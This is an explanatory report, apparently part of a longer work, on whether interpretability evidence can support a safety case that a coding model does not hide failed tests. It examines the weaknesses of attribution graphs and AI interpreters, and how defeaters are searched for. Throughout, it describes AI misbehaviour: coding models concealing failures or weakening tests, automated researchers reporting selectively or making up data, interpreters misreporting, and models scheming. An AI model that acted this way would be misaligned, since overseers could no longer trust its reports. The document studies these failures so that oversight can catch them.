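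If the coding model learned to conceal failures late in training, for example because users rated cheerful summaries more highly, a transcoder trained on an earlier version would be least accurate on that new behaviour. Its scores on ordinary text would not reveal the problem. Developers have a reason to reuse old transcoders because training new ones takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with nine billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on a high-end AI chip, and frontier models are far larger.

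### Testing the graph on the target model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model. Its example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that the model used a Texas feature as an intermediate step. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

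Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions more broadly by switching off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the target, and compared how the disturbances spread. One layer later, the two disturbances pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short chains than for long ones, and the chain from a test log to a closing message may be long.

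A claim of absence is especially vulnerable to features that have little influence in the graph but a large effect in the target model, because the interpreter would overlook them. Ameisen and colleagues saw relatively few such features in the examples they plotted. But a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with many of them, so the developer should measure how common they are in the coding model on runs with failed tests.

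When attention is fixed, an intervention testing a direct link between two features is almost certain to succeed, because it repeats the calculation that produced the link. Its success therefore proves little. A more informative test checks whether the effect continues through the next features in the chain. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen-3 models completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an". The effect was much weaker when they prevented other features from responding, so most of it passed through intermediate features, as their graphs had indicated.

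Birardi and Paulo let attention change, which makes the test harder. They grouped the features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B by concept, then suppressed the groups for one US state and strengthened those for another. The model switched to the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features instead. For painters' first names, the success rate was only 18.9%. They counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they searched for a strength that would produce the switch. The random features had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but the percentages show what can work under favourable conditions.

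The need to search for an intervention strength also weakens the interpreter's negative result. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. If the interpreter only set its 12 suppressed features to zero, some of them may still have contributed to concealment.

### What a graph can leave out

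Error terms can hide a whole safety-relevant decision. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. The text was unlike the transcoder's training data. Long error logs with unusual formatting could cause the same problem.

Because the replacement model uses fixed attention patterns, its graphs do not explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it wrote "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right answer. A coding model could conceal a failure by attending only to the log lines that report passes. The graph would then show passed tests leading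 to a report of success, with no sign that a failure had been left out.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can cause a behaviour. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress others that would make the model decline to answer. If the coding model doesn't mention a failure, the main cause may be that a feature for mentioning failures was inactive. The model's omission is also hard to trace because the graph starts from tokens that the model was likely to write. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing graphs from pairs of prompts to find features that are active in only one of them.

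Pruning can remove a mechanism whose individual links are weak. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. The circuits people then describe can be even smaller. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that in one study of a very small model, circuits of about 100 features explained most of the behaviour, but the circuits the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness.

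Finally, a circuit that can produce a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that models often have redundant routes to the same result. Different descriptions can also pass the same test. For the prompt about Dallas, people had selected 21 features, while Birardi and Paulo's software selected 458. Strengthening the features people selected changed the model's answer to Austin for 38 of 49 other states, and strengthening those the software selected did so for 40. Finding a route by which failed tests lead to an honest closing message therefore does not rule out a second route that sometimes overrides it.

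| Defeater | Test | Doubt that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment runs through the error terms | In a failed run, insert the error terms from a matched run in which the test passed, and compare the messages | Another route may compensate for the change |
| Concealment runs through the choice of what to attend to | Exchange the attention patterns between the same runs | The result shows that attention matters, but not why |
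| Pruning removed the path | Trace again with looser settings, starting from words that would report the failure | Many very weak links may act together |
| The decisive feature was inactive | Compare runs in which the model does and does not mention the failure | The comparison covers only differences that someone thought to create |
| The transcoder uses a different rule or skips a step | Trace with other types of transcoder, and compare responses to small changes with those of the target | All the transcoders may share the fault |
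| The graphs apply only to the prompts traced | Use them to predict the effect of interventions on new kinds of run | Some kinds of run may be missing from the test |
| The circuit is sufficient but not unique | Disable it and check whether the behaviour persists | A backup route may work only in rare conditions |

Several of these tests need no labels, so they also help when the label on a node is wrong.

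### When a false model is true enough

Developers use a replacement model because it is readable, even though it is false in known ways. Barrett and colleagues accept such felicitous falsehoods when they are true enough for the decision, but they want decision-makers to watch for simplifications that the decision relies on too heavily, and to record whether the decision depends on anything they do not understand, item by item.

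The replacement model is often accurate enough to support a claim that a mechanism exists. Researchers only need the graph to help them find the right experiment, which they then run on the target model. For example, intervening on the Texas feature changed the target model's answer, whether or not the rest of the graph was accurate.

When a developer instead uses the graph to claim that a mechanism is absent, no experiment follows the empty search, so the mechanism could be in any part that the replacement model omits. By Barrett and colleagues' criterion, the decision depends on the error terms and the attention patterns, so the developer cannot record them as harmless ignorance. The sideclaim that the omissions do not matter for concealment therefore needs evidence about what the omitted parts do. Agreement rates and replacement scores measure only how much the replacement model omits.

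Exchanging error terms and attention patterns between runs is more relevant because it measures the effect on what the user learns. Engineers would prepare pairs of runs that are identical except that a test fails in one and passes in the other. They would then insert the omitted parts from the passing run into the failing one. If the model then mentions the failure more often, something in those parts was helping to hide it, and if less often, they were helping the model report honestly. If nothing changes, even when the engineers exchange both parts at once, the sideclaim gains support.

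A null result here has the same weakness as one from the interpreter's own search, because the exchange might be unable to reveal concealment. The engineers therefore need to test the exchange on copies of the coding model with planted concealment mechanisms, including some that depend on attention. They would also need to train or update the transcoder on the same version of the model, given what happened after the edit in *Circuit-Diff*.

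Without such evidence, the developer can still make the narrower claim that the search found no concealment in the part of the computation that the graphs cover. A replacement score of 0.6 measures a share of influence. It does not indicate how likely a concealment mechanism is to be in the other 40%, so it does not justify 60% confidence that the target model has none.

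## Doubts about how the AI interpreter investigated

The developer's claim about the coding model could be wrong even if every feature label is right and the replacement model is faithful, because the AI interpreter chose where to look, which experiments to run, when to stop and what to report. The sideclaim that the search would have found a concealment path therefore also depends on how well the interpreter investigated.

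### An investigation step by step

Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, is a useful example because it separates the stages of an investigation. It starts from a circuit, a set of attention heads and MLPs that earlier work found to matter for a task, and explains one component at a time. In one example, a two-layer model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x".

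HYVE began by recording the output of the first MLP. The output for "x" was far from the outputs for other letters (a distance of about 2.65), which were almost identical to each other (0.04 to 0.07). HYVE hypothesised that this MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c". The effect was about 0.97, on a scale where 1 means that the model's answer changes as if the letter itself had changed, so HYVE accepted the hypothesis.

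HYVE can make up to five attempts to run code in each stage and test up to three hypotheses per component. If none of the three succeeds, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and goes on to the next component. At the end it gives each component a role and summarises the circuit.

The prompt for that summary describes all components as validated, including the unresolved ones. A tentative explanation can therefore appear confirmed in the summary, although nobody meant to mislead. In the coding model's case, the interpreter might fail to get an intervention working on one feature and still list that feature as ruled out.

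### How often the explanations are right

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small circuits with 163 components. The models are semi-synthetic. Each has learned to follow the steps of a short program in particular components, so the right explanation is known from the program. HYVE had to give each component one of five tags, describe its role in words, and state what the whole circuit does. Two language models scored the written answers, and the lower score counted. For 17 of the components, people rated how well HYVE's planned experiments tested its hypotheses.

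| Language model running HYVE | Tags right | Quality of descriptions (0–1) | Tasks right | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The best tag score, 79%, is less impressive than it looks. Three of the tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads, so a rule that gave every component the most common tag for its type would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%) without any experiment. The descriptions are harder to guess, and their best score was 0.59.

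Most failures arose after HYVE formed a hypothesis. With the three stronger language models, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, but the plans for testing them were often incomplete. In a circuit that detects spam, for example, HYVE hypothesised that an MLP combined information from earlier words, then planned an experiment that could show only whether the MLP mattered. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but almost half of its code failed, typically because of programming errors such as arrays of the wrong shape. It left the most components unresolved of the three stronger models.

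It is hard to judge whether the interpreter ran the right experiment, even after reading its plan. Two human raters agreed closely on whether a description was right (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but much less on whether a plan tested its hypothesis (0.37).

Code can also run without errors and give a wrong result. If a bug makes an intervention act on the wrong word, the program may finish normally and report no effect. An agent trying to confirm a hypothesis would notice that its prediction had failed. But in a search for concealment, finding no effect suggests that the model isn't concealing anything, so the bug would wrongly support the developer's safety case. The developer can check for such bugs by running the same code on a feature with a known effect, such as the feature for bananas in *The Secret Agenda*.

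Without a fixed order of work, an agent may skip the experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same Claude model as HYVE. Both identified 77% of the tasks correctly, so scoring only the final answers would not have shown that they worked differently. Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

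### A circuit in a real model

Khan and colleagues also tested HYVE on Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text. They chose ten components related to adding three numbers, including some that seem important but have little effect. When HYVE used Claude Sonnet 4.6, human raters judged 8 of its 10 descriptions correct and 2 partly correct. With GPT-5.4, they judged 6 correct and 3 partly correct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, they judged 7 wrong. Ten components are too few to rank the three models, but Gemini's result suggests that a developer cannot assume a benchmark score carries over to the target model.

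Gemini's usual mistake was to treat a signal that correlates with the answer as a cause of it. The model's last MLP had the strongest such signal of any MLP tested, but removing it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

The opposite mistake would be worse for a claim of absence, and HYVE came close to making it. Running on Claude, it hypothesised that one attention head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head left accuracy unchanged. HYVE then proposed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by also removing two stronger heads. In the researchers' own tests, with those two heads already removed, removing the backup cut accuracy from 41% to 12%.

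HYVE kept investigating because its instructions state that every component it receives matters for the task, so a null result needed an explanation. An interpreter searching for concealment has no such reason to continue. It would take the same null result to mean that the component is not involved in concealment, and would stop one experiment too early.

### Right answers from memory or guesswork

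Researchers often test interpreters on circuits that people have already explained. Haklay and colleagues tested their own agent this way on six circuits from the literature. Each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions, and a second language model matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of them. The agent scored fairly well, but so did a simpler system that gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass.

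One possible reason is memory. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, on which the agent runs, what it knew about this circuit, it listed attention heads and their published roles without running any experiment. Yet during its investigations the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. A reviewer could easily have overlooked the recall, although one explanation from the simpler system used the paper's name for a type of head. For another circuit, Claude showed no sign of remembering the paper but could guess a mechanism much like the published one.

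To find out how far the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it read them:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The agent's scores fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain its scores. At lower values they barely fell, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it was filling the gaps from memory. The test cannot distinguish these explanations.

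Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. The software exchanges the part that decides where each head attends, then separately the part that decides what it writes, and measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move each time:

distance between two heads = ½ (*d*_attend + *d*_write)

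Here each *d* is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. The agent has sorted the heads into groups that supposedly share a function. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the head fits its group well, and a negative score means it fits another group better. On five circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent therefore found some real structure, but usually less than the human researchers had.

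This test checks how the agent grouped the heads, not how it described them. If the agent correctly grouped four heads but described them as reporting failures when they actually suppress such reports, its score would be the same. The test also covers only attention heads, and it doesn't work for a head that does a job no other head does.

Nobody has published a circuit for the coding model, so the interpreter cannot recall one. It can still guess, because a language model can describe a plausible mechanism for honest test reporting without looking at any results. To rule this out, the developer can give the interpreter shuffled results for some features without saying so. If the interpreter still describes an orderly, honest mechanism, its description did not come from the results.

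### Whether internal tools improve the investigation

A related doubt is that the interpreter may learn nothing from the target model's internals that it could not have learned from the transcripts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function for generating random numbers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the upper limit. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

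The researchers collected 1,294 proposed edits of this kind for Gemma, about half of which had changed the model's behaviour. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the chance that each edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could use one of three tools for reading activations: sparse autoencoder features with labels, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

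None of the tools helped the predictor, as measured by AUROC (the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a false one). Across different numbers of tool calls and amounts of output, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The researchers found the same with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

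The tools changed individual predictions, but made them worse about as often as better. Their outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked the two. The natural language autoencoder's output contained the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered, so the predictor had to infer causes from concepts that appeared together.

A language model may be able to propose the right hypothesis from behaviour alone, and the harder task is to decide which hypothesis is true. This weakens the defence that such tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested that defence on the four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published for their natural language autoencoder. They described each behaviour to two Claude models that predate the publication and asked for likely causes. In every case, the published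 cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

The study's predictor could only read activations, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The negative result therefore does not cover attribution graphs or feature suppression, both of which the coding model's interpreter used. The same types of tool have helped in audits of models with planted behaviours, where the planted concept stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. However, *Pando* (2026) points out that if better questioning of the target model would have revealed the same rule, an apparent gain from internal tools may only reflect better questioning.

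The main danger for the safety case is double counting. The developer presents the interpreter's report as evidence in addition to behavioural tests, but if the interpreter wrote it mostly from the transcripts, the report repeats the behavioural evidence. The developer can test this by giving a second agent the transcripts but no access to the internals, then comparing the two reports. Findings that appear in both may still be true, but they need support from an intervention before they count as evidence from inside the model.

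### Reports that go beyond the experiments

A competent investigation can still end in a misleading report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. When choosing which experiments to report, both systems favoured those with strong test results, even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes made up data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper. An AI interpreter that selected results this way might try several interventions on a suspicious feature and report only the one with the clearest result.

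The requester's wording can also change the conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents test, 20 times each, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the prompt told the agents to look for results that support the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates stayed essentially the same, but the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Code had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, rather than adopting a more lenient one. A prompt that only gave the agents an opinion about immigration did not shift their estimates or verdicts.

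This evidence comes from social science, but the remedy also applies to interpretability. The developer can set the rule before the interpreter starts. For instance, the rule could be that a feature counts as ruled out only if suppressing it and strengthening it each change the rate of reported failures by less than two percentage points. Ordinary software can then apply the rule to the measurements.

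An AI interpreter may report "nothing found" when the evidence is only inconclusive. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of statistical results, one of which had too little data to show whether an effect existed. With a neutral prompt, 1 of 30 reports misstated this result. When the prompt asked for the strongest case that the findings mattered, all 30 did. Most of these called the result a credible null, although the study was too small to establish one.

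That mistake closely resembles the one the developer has to fear, which is reporting that there is no mechanism when the search was inconclusive. Telling the interpreter to be as suspicious as possible would not solve the problem. In the same study, with a prompt for harsh criticism, 21 of 30 reports misstated the inconclusive result and 29 of 30 cast unjustified doubt on a real effect. With a prompt for complete honesty, only 4 reports made the first error and none made the second. The study used artificial data and a language model as judge, so these rates should not be applied to other interpreters.

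Finally, an interpreter could deliberately misreport what it found.

### Faults in one finding and faults in all of them

Most of these defeaters can affect either a single finding or the whole investigation, depending on what caused the fault.

| Defeater | When it affects one finding | When it affects every finding |
|---|---|---|
| The search stopped early | The interpreter gave up on one feature after its code failed | The budget or stopping rule was too tight throughout |
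| The report omits failed experiments | One unresolved feature appears as ruled out | The report format has no place for unresolved results |
| The interpreter recalled or guessed the answer | One component resembles a published example | The interpreter wrote its account mainly from the transcripts |
| The conclusion fits what the requester wants | The request for one experiment hinted at the expected result | The opening instructions favour one verdict |
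| The interpreter misreported deliberately | The developer could not safely assume that the fault was limited to one finding | Nothing the interpreter wrote can serve as evidence on its own |

Under the rules for defeaters in Assurance 2.0, even one faulty finding leaves the top claim unsupported, because the feature that the interpreter wrongly ruled out could be the one that conceals failures. The repair depends on the fault. If one experiment failed, the engineers can repeat it and restore the claim. If the opening instructions favoured a verdict, the engineers have to discard every verdict, but they can keep the measurements and judge them again. If the interpreter deliberately misreported, they can't rely on its account of its own checks either. They could use only the records that ordinary software made during the search, provided that the interpreter could not alter them.

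A fault that affects every finding makes several argument steps fail together, so further findings from the same interpreter add less support than the same number of independent findings would.

### What logs, reruns and blind samples can refute

Barez and colleagues propose five layers of guardrails for automated interpretability, which address different defeaters. People would check a random sample of the explanations. The pipeline would repeat its work in different ways and test some explanations by intervention. Auditors would try to fool the pipeline. It would also report a confidence level, and its developers would measure its error rate on mechanisms that people already understand. Regulators would treat its output as a hypothesis until people or causal tests had confirmed it, and would ask for a new analysis when the target model or the pipeline changed.

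Complete logs are the best answer to doubts that the AI interpreter stopped early or left out failures. Software can compare the report with the log to check that an intervention was run for every feature listed as ruled out, that the report mentions every failed experiment, and that it presents no unresolved hypothesis as a finding. These checks are simple counts, so they don't need a second AI. Khan and colleagues likewise want incomplete and failed experiments to stay visible to human reviewers.

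Finding subtler faults requires reading the logs. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological faults in AI-written research. It judged correctly 51% of the time, close to chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. An auditor that is wrong in a quarter of cases still cannot refute a defeater by itself. Logs also cannot show whether the interpreter should have run an experiment it never thought of, or whether it ran the experiments properly but then took its explanation from memory.

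A rerun with the same model and prompt can rule out only chance. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE three times on 31 tasks, and the share of tasks it identified correctly varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. But a stable average doesn't rule out the same mistakes in every run. Changing the model or the instructions is more informative. A different language model might have exposed Gemini's seven wrong descriptions of the addition circuit, since Claude made no such errors there. The developer can also test whether the requester's wording shaped the conclusion by having the interpreter judge the same measurements under differently worded instructions. If the verdict changes, it came at least partly from the wording.

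Blind review of a sample by human experts is the only one of these checks that does not depend on an AI's reading of the evidence. Barez and colleagues want the sample to cover different types of feature and levels of difficulty. The experts should not know which items were chosen at random, which an automated check had flagged, and which had already passed other tests. Otherwise they might examine the flagged items closely and accept the others with little scrutiny. For the coding model, the experts should start from the raw passages and measurements and record their own conclusion before they see the interpreter's.

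A sample is good at finding widespread faults and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose that the interpreter dismissed 6,000 features because of their labels, and that experts check 5% of them, or 300. If 1% of the dismissals were wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only one dismissal was wrong, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. A clean sample can therefore refute the defeater that the interpreter was often careless, assuming that the experts recognise errors, but not the defeater that it missed the one feature that matters. The developer doesn't need to sample the 12 features that the interpreter suppressed, because people can repeat all 12 experiments.

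The wording of the claim should reflect any remaining doubt. Barez and colleagues recommend that a report state what share of the model the analysis covered, for example by claiming that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Similarly, the developer could write that the interpreter found no concealment path in 380 of 400 failed runs, suppressed 12 features, and dismissed the others by their labels. This claim is weaker than "the model has no mechanism for concealing failed tests", but it lets a reviewer see what the search did not cover.

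## Searching for defeaters that the list has missed

Engineers can use a complete log or a blind sample to refute a defeater only after someone has thought of it. Even if the developer of the coding model lists every doubt raised so far about the labels, the replacement model and the interpreter's conduct, and engineers refute them all, the conclusion still depends on the list being complete, as in any eliminative argument.

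In symbols, let *C* be the claim and *D*₁ to *D*ₙ the listed ways in which it could be false. Refuting them all establishes

¬*D*₁ ∧ ¬*D*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*D*ₙ

but *C* follows only with the further premise

¬*C* → (*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ … ∨ *D*ₙ)

which means that if the claim were false, at least one item on the list would be true. This premise is the sideclaim that the list is complete. Positive cases need something similar, since Bloomfield and colleagues require confidence that no overlooked doubt could change the judgement. They compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, in which engineers look systematically for ways a system could cause harm.

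In practice the sideclaim is "these are all the credible defeaters", which nobody can prove. The developer can support it with a record of who searched, which methods they used, and how many known faults those methods find elsewhere. The word "credible" also needs support, because it lets the developer leave out doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it.

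Engineers sometimes dismiss real defeaters. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how four engineers wrote an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. The engineers listed 105 defeaters. Three CERN experts then identified six relevant ones that the engineers had missed or dismissed. The engineers had listed two of these but classified them as irrelevant, three appeared in the case as ordinary claims, and one was entirely new. Viger and colleagues calculate that the engineers had found 102 of 108 defeaters, or 94%. The true share is probably lower, because the experts corrected an existing list instead of first writing their own, and because the calculation omits any defeater that neither group thought of.

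### Questioning every sideclaim

A reviewer can start with the sideclaims, because each one states a condition the argument depends on. For each, the reviewer supposes that it is false while everything beneath it is true, and tries to describe how that could happen.

One sideclaim in the coding model's case is that the model can hide a test failure only by deleting the test, reporting a false pass or omitting the failure. Suppose that the model does none of these and the user still doesn't learn of the failure. The model could have weakened the test, for example by changing it to accept any number instead of exactly 100. The test would then pass, and the closing message would truthfully report the pass. The interpreter never looked for a path to this outcome, so the top claim is unsupported until the developer adds test weakening to the decomposition and repeats the search.

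Another sideclaim is that the 20 untraced runs are like the other 380. It would be false if, for example, the interpreter skipped those runs because they were too long for its tools. Users are least likely to read the whole log of a long run, so concealment would matter most in those runs.

Some doubts appear only when reviewers compare branches of the argument. In the CERN project, each engineer wrote one branch, and the team met twice a week to look for connections. One claim was that certain blocks would safely absorb stray particles, but the blocks could withstand the heat only from a beam of normal density, which a different system had to maintain. The coding model's case could similarly fail even if each branch were sound. For example, the evidence about labels might come from features of a sparse autoencoder, while the attribution graphs consist of transcoder features.

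### Guide words for each stage

Chemical engineers look for hazards by applying a fixed set of guide words to each part of a plant. At a valve, "none" prompts the question of what happens if nothing flows. Reviewers can do the same for each stage of the interpreter's work:

| Stage | None | Partial | Other than | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | No run contains a failure that the model itself caused | Recording stops before the end of long runs | The recorded model is a compressed copy of the one users get | Recording starts after the model has read the test result |
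| Extracting features | No feature captures the mechanism | One feature captures part of it | The dictionary comes from ordinary prose, not code | The dictionary covers only layers after the decision |
| Labelling | Rarely active features have no label | The label gives one of several meanings | A numbering error attaches the label to the wrong feature | The passages begin after the failed test |
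| Tracing | No graph covers the editing of tests | Graphs cover only a few words of the message | Graphs explain the wording, not the content | Tracing covers only the closing message |
| Investigating | No experiment changes the attention patterns | The interpreter suppresses features singly, never in groups | A bug suppresses a different feature | Suppression starts after the feature has had its effect |
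| Reporting | Unresolved features do not appear | The report covers only the last session | The report describes another version of the model | The report arrives after the release decision |

Many of these doubts are familiar, but the last column adds several new ones. In a long coding run, the model may decide to hide a failure when it first reads the test output, thousands of words before its closing message. If the interpreter suppresses the responsible feature only while the model writes that message, the message stays the same and the interpreter wrongly rules out that feature as the cause. Engineers can test for this by suppressing the feature from the first line of test output onwards. Labelling has a related weakness, because a labelling model that reads short passages may see a positive summary without the failure that came long before it. "Summaries of test output" would then seem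 a good label.

The table covers only the stages and words that someone chose. A fault that affects every stage, such as a task set that doesn't represent real use, has no row of its own.

### Working backward from known failures

Reviewers can also start from failures that researchers have already observed in interpretability, and ask what would rule out each one here:

- **A hidden backup.** In Llama 3 8B, removing one attention head had no effect until researchers also removed two stronger ones. The corresponding defeater is "Unless one of the 12 features that the interpreter suppressed has a backup". Engineers can test it by suppressing features in groups.
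- **An outdated replacement.** After researchers edited a fact in a model, a transcoder trained on the old version fitted worst on that fact. Here the defeater is "Unless the model learned to conceal failures after the transcoder's training data were collected".
- **A search that cannot succeed.** Language models lied in a game while most of their features with labels about deception stayed inactive. This suggests the defeater "Unless the same search would also find nothing in a model that does conceal failures". It challenges the whole search, and only a planted-mechanism test could answer it.

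*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) suggests giving people checklists of defeaters as an alternative to automation. A checklist of interpretability failures would be easy to reuse, but it can contain only failures that someone has noticed, and researchers have studied most of those failures in small models.

### Language models that propose defeaters

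In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They gave it one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find, then compared its answers with 123 defeaters that analysts had listed for the collider's protection system and for a drone's battery. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched over a third, and missed 17. It also proposed five plausible defeaters for the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to dodge repeated interference, such as attacking birds.

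GPT-3.5 did worst on defeaters about unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider described how the system responds to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. People had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could be mistaken for it, but GPT-3.5 produced no defeater about the choice of signal. In the coding model's case, a critic with this weakness would look for faults in the search for deleted tests, false passes and omitted failures, but would not check whether there was a fourth way to hide a failure.

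Graydon and Lehman object to tests that count how many known defeaters a model recovers. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been reproducing their training data. The objection is weaker for the drone case, which the researchers had only recently written. Memorization also doesn't explain the five new defeaters.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a later study in which eight practitioners used a language model while developing assurance cases. They adopted about 32% of the defeaters it proposed. About 23% of the defeaters identified during the study came only from people and about 30% came only from the model, so each would have missed many alone.

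The quality of proposed defeaters is hard to judge. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 172 defeaters from GPT-4 that two human reviewers had scored from 0 to 2 on how well each stated what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered. The reviewers often disagreed, and their kappa ranged from −0.02, slightly worse than chance, to 0.44.

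Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers mainly on defeaters the reviewers agreed on and tested them on the disputed ones. They report an average F1 of 0.84 for the "what" and "why" marks. This score apparently counts a mark as correct if it matches either reviewer, since the same classifier scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against individual reviewers. The classifier gave the top mark in 169 of 184 cases, and the published totals imply that always giving the top mark would have matched at least one reviewer in 171. These results therefore provide little evidence that the classifier can separate strong defeaters from weak ones. Even a perfect classifier would judge only the defeaters on the list and could not show whether any were missing.

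### False alarms and shared blind spots

Viger argues that a language model's mistakes do less harm here than elsewhere in a safety case. A false defeater creates unjustified doubt, which makes engineers too cautious, whereas a false claim of safety creates unjustified confidence. Investigating a defeater is worthwhile whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it is true, *L* is the loss if it is true and nobody checks, and *c* is the cost of checking. If a check takes one day and a missed concealment mechanism would do harm worth 1,000 days of work, the developer should investigate any defeater with more than a 0.1% chance of being true.

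This reasoning holds for one defeater at a time, but a long list of them can itself cause engineers to miss something. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, warns that long machine-written lists can overwhelm reviewers and displace their own thinking. When he asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters of a real project, both identified the general class of the defeater he considered most important, but neither named the defeater itself. A developer could reduce this risk by asking for only a few defeaters per sideclaim and having people write their own lists first.

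An AI critic may also miss faults it shares with the interpreter. If a language model judged "summaries of test output" to be a good label, the same model will probably accept that label when reviewing the case. A model from another company may help, but Bloomfield points out that common training data make two models' lists of defeaters less independent than they look. More capable models would have fewer faults, but the remaining faults would be just as likely to be shared.

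The developer can measure how well the critic detects faults by putting known ones into a copy of the case, such as a misleading label or a missing item in a decomposition, and counting how many it finds. Some should be faults that the interpreter made and people caught, because a similar model is most likely to overlook those.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on. It then argued that Gemini's test results showed the model lacked at least one of these abilities.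 DeepMind also listed defeaters for this argument.

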